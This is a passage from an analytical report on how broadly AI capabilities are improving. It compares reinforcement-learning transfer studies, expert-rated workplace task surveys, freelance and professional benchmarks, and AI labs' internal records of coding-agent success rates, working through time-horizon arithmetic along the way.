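| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
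| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Detecting made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Scores in programming and science rose in both Qwen experiments, but by less in the second. Instruction following and the detection of made-up statements improved slightly in the first and got worse in the second. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics in the later study, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each declined on the rest. Training on mathematics can improve other skills, but whether it does depends on the model and the details of training.

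The planning scores call for particular caution because the same model scored 10.7% before training in one study and 54.3% in the other, yet scored near 65% after training in both. The two groups probably used different prompts or ways of extracting answers, so most of the 55-point gain in the first study may come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Li, Pan and colleagues found that scores could drop severely when training and testing used different prompt formats.

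This one test has a large effect on Huan and colleagues' summary measure of how much improvement carried over from mathematics to other reasoning. The measure divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report about 80%, but using 54.3% as the planning baseline gives about 14%.

Imitation sometimes works better than reinforcement learning. In the later study, it raised Qwen's contest-mathematics score to 63%, nearly twice what reinforcement learning achieved, but lowered the model's programming score to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning mostly did less damage outside mathematics.

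### How much the source domain matters

Training on mathematics seems to carry over unusually well to other domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares guaranteed minimum levels of performance across twelve pairs of training and test domains. In nine pairs, the guaranteed minimum was higher than for the untrained model. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, while SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated. Developers of the model *Falcon-H1R* (2026) likewise found that training on code alone gave the best programming scores but improved mathematics and science much less than training on mathematics did.

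Even training on mathematics can make a model worse at other tasks. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics contest problems, which raised its average score on logic puzzles from 9% to 24% but lowered its programming average from 67% to 61%. Training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, lowered the programming average to 30%. When they mixed the two kinds of mathematics, it fell only to 64%.

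Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared six domains by training Qwen models of two sizes on 3,000 examples from each. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because pre-training data contain a lot of mathematics, code and science, so later training can draw out knowledge the model already has.

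Training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard ones. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems in the training data, the score on contest mathematics rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Two models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less on a set of logic-grid puzzles. The mixed-domain model, which was smaller but had been trained on such puzzles, scored 39%, though it did slightly worse than the other two on a standard mathematics test. So a model can become good at many things at once, but it may need training data for each of them.

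### Work without an answer key

Most everyday requests have no single right answer, so developers often train models on them with a reward model, a second AI model that has learned from human preferences to score responses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared reward models with automatic checking. They started each run from the same small Qwen model and used 5,000 prompts, changing only which prompts they used and the source of the reward.

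| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given the correct answers. Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers improved conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. Adding more checkable problems did not close this gap. Another model trained on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3 on conversation.

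This result suggests that AI can improve at work that is hard to check. But another AI model judged the conversations, and it may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained on a second test after they adjusted for length and formatting, which rules out the simplest version of this problem, that both models just favor a certain length or format. Even so, good conversation is much easier to judge than a plan whose results come years later.

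### New skills or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning may teach a model something new, or only make it use its existing abilities more reliably. If it mostly does the second, its gains should run out once the model reliably does everything it already could.

One way to test what training improved is to give both the trained and untrained models many more attempts. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33% with one attempt per problem. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. But on BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the success rate from 34% to 51% even with 1,024 attempts.

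They also used another AI model to group the solutions to each of 240 questions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7, although 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts. They argue that training makes a model favour strategies that worked on the training problems, which helps on other tasks that need the same strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones.

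The same training run can also improve different skills at very different speeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted straight lines to scores against the logarithm of computing power. The lines imply the following gains, in percentage points, for each doubling of the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
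| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Easier mathematics (MATH500) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A percentage point is harder to gain on some tests than on others, so the ratios between rows mean little. But steady gains also required exponentially growing inputs in this kind of training.

An S-shaped curve fitted the same scores about as well as the straight line. To see which would predict better, Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended the training to nearly twice the computing power. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both domains began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

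### Whether every domain can get the same treatment

Some people expect laboratories to build training tasks and graders for one domain after another, or automated research to eventually do it for them. The success of mixed training and reward models supports this expectation. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) lists further attempts to go beyond mathematics and code, including rubrics (written marking criteria) and methods that need no separate checker.

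Graders can improve as well. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a trained grader for computer use that can inspect the computer before deciding whether a task succeeded. It agreed with the reference verdicts 74% of the time without inspections and 82% of the time with up to two rounds of inspection. It also beat the competing graders in two environments it was not trained on.

But a grader that is right 82% of the time may not be good enough for hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of its attempts, and the grader is equally accurate on successes and failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader rewards 41 of the 50 successes and 171 of the 950 failures, so about four out of five rewards go to failures. If the model succeeded half the time, 82% of the rewards would go to successes. An imperfect grader is therefore least useful on the tasks the model fails most often, where it has the most to learn.

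A lack of data, grading or physical experience is also expected to hold some domains back. A single robot would need about three years to make the 1.6 million attempts in the academic training run, at one minute each. Simulation can replace some of that experience, but only if the simulator is accurate enough. Clinical trials and long business projects take much longer than robot attempts.

Open-ended scientific work gives some support to both views. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) asked models for as many different ideas as possible for each of 155 scientific questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 acceptable ideas per question without extended reasoning and 31 to 35 with it, so reasoning helped even where there was no answer key. But OpenAI's models, which improved strongly on general creative questions, seemed to level off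 on the scientific ones. An AI judge checked that the ideas were coherent and distinct, but nobody tested whether they would work.

Even the optimistic expectation doesn't imply that all capabilities will improve at once. If laboratories have to build tasks and graders for each domain, progress will probably speed up in one domain after another, starting with those that are easiest to grade or most profitable.

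The optimistic view could be tested when a laboratory starts training on a new domain, such as management. If scores there began to rise as fast as in software, and people or later outcomes confirmed the improvement, that would be strong evidence for the optimistic view. The pessimistic view would look more plausible if the training grader's scores kept rising while independent judges saw little change, or if progress stayed slow despite years of heavy spending.

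Epoch AI found acceleration in mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML. This fits both views, since laboratories may not yet have added other kinds of work to their training. To tell the two views apart, outsiders would need to know when laboratories added each domain and how much they spent on it.

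## Workplace tasks judged by experienced workers

A program can mark mathematics and code, but most office work needs a person to judge it. The largest study of such work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It uses more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers by people who had done the jobs in question. Newer models did better on both short and long tasks, and in nearly every kind of job. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI improves broadly.

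### Two patterns and one slope

In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, while their success rate on other tasks hardly changes. In a "rising tide", success rates increase gradually on many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues distinguish the two by plotting success rate against how long tasks take people. A steep slope indicates crashing waves, and a flat slope indicates a rising tide.

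The table shows why, using two made-up models. Both start with a 50% chance of succeeding at one-hour tasks and improve until the same is true of ten-hour tasks. The steep curve has the average slope of METR's software tasks, 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The flat curve has the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, 0.27 per tenfold increase.

| Task length for a person | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
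|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 98% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 2% | 12% | 37% | 43% |

On the steep curve, success rates rise by 38 percentage points for tasks of one to ten hours and by about 10 points for the shortest and longest tasks. On the flat curve, they rise by 6 or 7 points for every task. Both models' time horizons grew tenfold, so the same growth in horizon can come with very different gains in success rate.

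The slope concerns only task length. AI models could improve equally on short and long tasks and still lag in whole occupations, so job families need a separate comparison.

### How the survey worked

O\*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks in each occupation. Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 of these tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could probably save at least 10% of a worker's time, then had GPT-5 turn these into concrete assignments of about 150 words. In one, a restaurant's till has failed and the worker must write three bills for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and two tax rates. In another, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer.

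Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment, with a limit of 700 words per answer. The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They first confirmed that the assignment was realistic and typical of the task. Then they scored each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager might, and estimated how long the work would take a person. They were not told that AI had written the answers. About 43% of the data first collected failed quality checks and was replaced.

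A score of 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 means it matches the quality of an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better. Over all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages include old and small models, and frontier models did better. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the share of frontier models' answers scoring at least 7 rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

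### Why the curve is so flat

When a task takes ten times as long, the chance of success falls from 60% to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's original data and got a slope of 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%. (METR's own average of about 2.0 is steeper still, probably because METR fits each model separately.)

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference. METR's tasks include very short ones that models almost always get right, but leaving those out only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Pooling many models could hide steep individual curves, but most models also had flat curves individually. They think the kind of work is a more likely reason. METR's software tasks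 mostly have a definite right result, whereas a training plan can be good enough in many ways.

Newer models had almost the same slope as older ones but performed better overall, so performance on short and long tasks improved together. Large models, by contrast, beat small ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

### How fast the tide is rising

The first edition of the study appeared in April 2026, while the survey was still under way. The July edition has more than three times as many ratings.

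| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |
| Ratings | over 17,000 | over 60,000 |
| Slope per tenfold increase in task length | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Doubling time of task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success, score of 7 or more | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Behind these figures is a simple equation for the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

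p / (1 − p) = c · e^(0.41·R)

Here *R* is a model's release date in years, and *c* depends on the length of the task. The odds therefore grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The success rate *p* does not grow exponentially. It rises by about 0.41·p·(1 − p) a year, which is 10 percentage points when the rate is 60% but fewer than 4 when it is 90%. Progress over the study period was broad, with success rising by 8 to 10 points a year at every task length.

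The doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than any in METR's software record only because the curve is flat. The doubling time equals the slope times log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30), divided by the yearly growth in log-odds. For frontier models alone, the slope is 0.31 and the yearly growth is 0.41, so the doubling time is 0.31 × 0.30 / 0.41, or about 0.23 years. With METR's slope of 2.0, the same improvement in the odds would give a doubling time of almost 18 months. Mertens and colleagues warn about this effect and prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

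The odds allow a fairer comparison with software. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 2.8 a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 6 if it doubles every four. In the workers' ratings, the factor is only 1.5. The tasks and the scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but taken at face value, these figures mean that AI is improving at both kinds of work, and considerably faster at software.

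Both projections assume that AI keeps improving at the rate of 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues called the April projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow down, and they repeated the warning in July. If the trend holds, frontier models of late 2026 should succeed on about 80% of tasks that take an hour and a half, so a new round of ratings with those models would be a good test of the trend before 2029.

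### Differences between job families

O\*NET sorts occupations into 22 job families. The table shows a selection from the July edition.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 920 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | 1,060 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 5,680 |
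| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | 6,050 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 6,510 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |

Repair work ranks first and law last. The survey left out purely physical tasks, so the repair figure covers jobs such as writing up an inspection, not mending an engine. Computing ranks below healthcare support, but the computing tasks were much longer and probably harder, so the ranking doesn't show that AI is worse at computing in general. The legal figure is based on only about 120 assignments.

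The odds of success were 2.2 times as high in repair as in law. If both improve at the study's overall pace, law is about two years behind. The spread shows how well AI performs in different occupations, not how fast it is improving in them, although Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, takes it to suggest that AI is advancing at different rates. When Mertens and colleagues compared older with newer models, most job families had gained similar amounts, with a few exceptions. That comparison matters more than the flat slope for judging whether capabilities improve together.

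The slopes also varied. In about half the families, success fell measurably on longer tasks, and in the others any change was too small to distinguish from zero. Slopes estimated from small samples can be unreliable. In April, personal care had by far the steepest measurable slope, 0.93, based on 485 ratings, but the estimate fell to 0.39 with 1,770 ratings.

### How far the result reaches

The survey covers only text tasks that a language model can attempt. Each assignment contained all the information needed, so the models never had to find the right file, work in unfamiliar software or ask a colleague what a client wanted. The survey also did not test them on physical work or on projects that take a team months. Broad improvement in this survey is therefore not evidence of improvement in those kinds of work.

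The standard for success, "minimally sufficient," was also low. That may do for a routine email, but a model's draft of a contract saves little time if someone has to check it line by line. Frontier models could handle tasks of only about five minutes at a required success rate of 80%. Because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, even a slightly higher standard makes the tasks models can handle much shorter. In the April edition, frontier models of mid-2024 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about three hours if a score of 7 was enough, but on tasks of only 9 minutes if they needed an 8.

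The ratings may have flattened the curve. *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with AI help, suggests that raters got tired or graded more generously on long tasks. This concern is reasonable because the leadership programme represents a week of work, yet a model answered it in at most 700 words. It is much harder for a rater to tell from a short outline whether the programme would work than to spot an error in a restaurant bill.

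Careless rating alone could not produce such a flat curve. If a quarter of all verdicts were coin tosses, true success rates of 90% and 10% would appear as 80% and 20%. About four in five verdicts would have to be coin tosses to flatten METR's slope to the one in the survey. It is harder to rule out that raters were more generous on longer tasks, because that would raise the scores where they should fall. Testing for this would require carrying out some of the long plans or having specialists check them closely.

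### Comparing AI with a professional's own work

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark that sets a higher standard, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A typical task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment as a spreadsheet. Other experts then compare a human's finished work with an AI model's and choose the better one or call it a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the experts' quality and that performance was improving roughly linearly.

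*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Brand and Burnham (2026), puts the top score as of February 2026 at 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to accompany gains in real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are tidier than real office work. Each task comes with only the material it requires, and the client asks no follow-up questions. About 5% of the tasks also ask for an analysis of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can now look up what happened.

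The Remote Labor Index uses entire freelance projects instead. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, at a median price of $200. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and music, but exclude physical work and anything that needs direct contact with the client. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

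When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores for three 2026 models of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best score grew more than sixfold in about eight months. That resembles exponential growth, but so does the start of an S-curve, and another eight months at the same pace would bring the score to 100%, the maximum.

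Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with much the same tools, though on a larger budget.

A pass rate can also hide progress. The Center for AI Safety shows three projects: a redesigned engagement ring, an animated advertisement, and a floor plan with pictures of a renovated bathroom. The newer models did visibly better on all three, but none of Fable 5's results was good enough to deliver to a client, so the improvement did not raise the score.

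### Why the three measures disagree

One model's results can differ greatly between measures. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

| | MIT FutureTech | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by GPT-5 from official task lists | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 10.6 hours (median 2.75) | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
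| Result | Text of up to 700 words | Mostly office documents | Mostly designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Standard | Usable without edits | As good as an expert's work | As good as the freelancer's work |
| Recent best result | Just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

The standard alone makes a large difference. In the MIT survey, 60% of answers were sufficient and 27% were superior. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar standards, so most of the gap between those two must come from differences in their tasks. Models are weaker at images, sound and graphical software than at text. Task length is a less convincing explanation. The tasks in APEX-Agents, a banking, consulting and legal benchmark that Brand and Burnham also review, take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30%. The benchmark's developers deliberately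 made the tasks hard and hid the useful files among irrelevant ones.

Ratings also depend on how closely judges inspect the work. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. Raters who only read a short text, as in the MIT survey, have fewer chances to notice that kind of failure.

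On the freelance projects, success also didn't fall as the time people needed increased. It rose slightly. Mertens and colleagues interpret a flat line as evidence of a rising tide, but the Center for AI Safety interprets it as evidence of jaggedness. Models can take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A flat line shows only that human working time doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones. Models could still improve in sudden jumps on groups of tasks that share some other feature, such as the need to hear.

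Gradual progress on small tasks can also look like sudden progress on whole projects. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a client accepts it only if all of them are right. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, succeeds on 12% of projects. At 95% per part, it succeeds on 36%, three times as many. However, longer projects on the Remote Labor Index did not fail more often, so if this effect explains the results there, working hours must be a poor measure of how many parts a project has.

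## Records of AI use inside the laboratories

AI researchers hand much of their own work to AI models, and in 2026 some laboratories began to publish how often the models succeed at it. The tasks come from real work rather than from tests, so they can be vague, badly documented or even impossible. But the laboratories mostly measure the success rates themselves and have commercial motives for what they publish. The tasks also all belong to AI research, a small part of "all capabilities".

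### OpenAI's success rates

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, gives detailed figures on how often OpenAI's coding agents completed tasks that researchers gave them.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In a first report in September, OpenAI estimated the agents' success by having an AI classifier judge their work. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

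AI judges can score work too high. The Decoder reports that on the Remote Labor Index, one scored Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. The error of OpenAI's classifier is probably smaller, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a client would accept a 3D model. If the classifier overrated work to the same degree in March and October, the rise between those months is more reliable than the level in either.

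The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks, while the November figures cover what agents completed on their own. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails about two in three day-long tasks when left alone could still meet that definition, because it allows human direction.

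Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

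The figures for broader categories were closer together. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

If all the tasks were equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would equal four doublings of the time horizon, assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6. At one doubling every four months, that is 16 months of progress, within a single company's research department. But monitoring tasks may be shorter. The figures also cover only one period, so they show that agents are worse at some kinds of work but not whether agents are improving more slowly at that work.

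### What the rises amount to

METR's formula can convert the two rises into doublings of the 50% time horizon. This is arithmetic, not a result that OpenAI published:

doublings = (log-odds in October − log-odds in March) / β

For the 2-to-4-hour tasks, the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, an increase of 1.05 in their natural logarithm. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 1.75 doublings. The same calculation gives about 2.1 for the 4-to-8-hour tasks. Over seven months, this is one doubling every 4.0 months for the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months for the longer ones, close to METR's benchmark trend.

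OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pace. TechRadar reports that it has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, that is a doubling about every 3.7 months. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's version uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's.

At face value, agents improved at real research tasks about as fast as models improved on METR's tests. But this calculation uses the slope from those tests, and with a flatter slope of 0.4, the same two rises would equal 2.6 and 3.2 doublings. Two dates are also too few to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

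### What researchers choose to delegate

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and system code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

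The success rates could also understate the agents' progress if researchers chose harder tasks of the same length over time. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks by giving October's agents the tasks from March, under the same conditions.

### The case against the exponential forecasts

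Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the laboratories' records contradict the exponential forecasts. He compares time horizons at 80% success from actual use at OpenAI and Google with those expected from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, based on the past relationship between the index and METR's measurements.

| Forecast compared with actual use | OpenAI | Google |
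|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the companies' own models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Index score of the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

AI 2027 is a forecast by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The last row is based on a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far shorter than the working days and weeks in the forecasts.

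As with computer use, a constant gap would only mean a delay. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast predicted.

### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

Naam's finding seems to conflict with the doublings calculated above, but they can both be right if agents became much better at long tasks and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

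A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart even on METR's tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% for that model and only 27 minutes at 80%. The gap is wider when a model's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's curve seems to have become flatter. In March, success fell from 23% to 13% when task length doubled, which implies a slope of 0.69. In October, it fell from 46% to 35%, which implies a slope of 0.46. The table shows the horizons with METR's fixed slope and with each month's own slope. The task lengths used for the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

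| Calculation | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.6, from 2-to-4-hour tasks | 42 min | 141 min | 8 min | 28 min |
| Slope 0.6, from 4-to-8-hour tasks | 38 min | 166 min | 8 min | 33 min |
| Each month's own slope | 51 min | 133 min | 13 min | 16 min |

In the last row, the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon barely changes and ends close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the calculation estimates success on tasks of a few minutes from success on tasks of several hours. Given the rounding in the published percentages alone, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 in October.

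Changes in what researchers delegate could change both horizons, even in opposite directions, without any change in the agents' ability. Watching a training run can take a person hours but may require little skill, so delegating more of it would raise success on long tasks and lengthen the 50% horizon. If researchers also stopped delegating easy short tasks, success on the remaining short tasks would fall and the 80% horizon would shrink.

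### Three objections

In an addendum to his essay, Naam responds to three objections.

One possible explanation for the gap is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure. This applies most to the 26.7-hour figure, which extends the link between the index and the time horizon beyond what METR's older tasks could measure reliably. If the 80% horizon had doubled every three to four months from Opus 4.5's level, it would have reached only two to four hours by September, which is still 11 to 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. The AI 2027 scenario, which doesn't use the index, is even further from actual use. A better measure would therefore narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

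Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that records from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the other companies' agents with the best model available from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's use of AI with its own models' scores. Naam adds that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its models do better in actual use.

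The third objection concerns impossible tasks, and it is the strongest. Researchers may ask agents for things that nobody could do, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. METR's tasks contain few such cases, since it normally takes their lengths from people who completed them. If a share *q* of real tasks is impossible, the formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − q) · σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

If some tasks are impossible, an agent needs more than 80% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the measured 80% horizon is 2.2 times shorter if 10% of tasks are impossible, 5 times shorter at 15% and 32 times shorter at 19%. At 20%, even a perfect agent would have an 80% horizon of zero.

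Impossible tasks could therefore explain almost any gap in level, depending on how common they are, but they less easily explain a widening gap. If their share stays constant, they shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. If their share rises, for example because researchers attempt more ambitious tasks, measured growth could slow. To measure the share, a laboratory would have to give people a sample of the same tasks and see how many they could complete.

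Naam is right that forecasts measured in hours of benchmark work have overstated how long a researcher can leave an agent unsupervised. His argument against exponential growth itself is weaker, because the success rates on longer tasks rose about as fast as forecast.

### Why people use unreliable agents so heavily

OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents despite the agents' low reliability. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 a day. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That amount doubled about every six weeks, growing far faster than the success rates improved.

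This makes sense if a failure wastes little time. A researcher who runs four agents at once can discard the bad results, as long as recognising them is quicker than doing the work. In a survey, researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents for three months. But use is a poor measure of ability, because it also depends on how much computing power the company makes available, and an agent that fails may use more of it than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

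### Google and Anthropic

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that models were automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. Both findings are consistent with an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes, though Google made the assessment itself.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. The share doubled more than four times in those six months, but it could not double twice more without passing 100%. The index also doesn't measure how good the work is.

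### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

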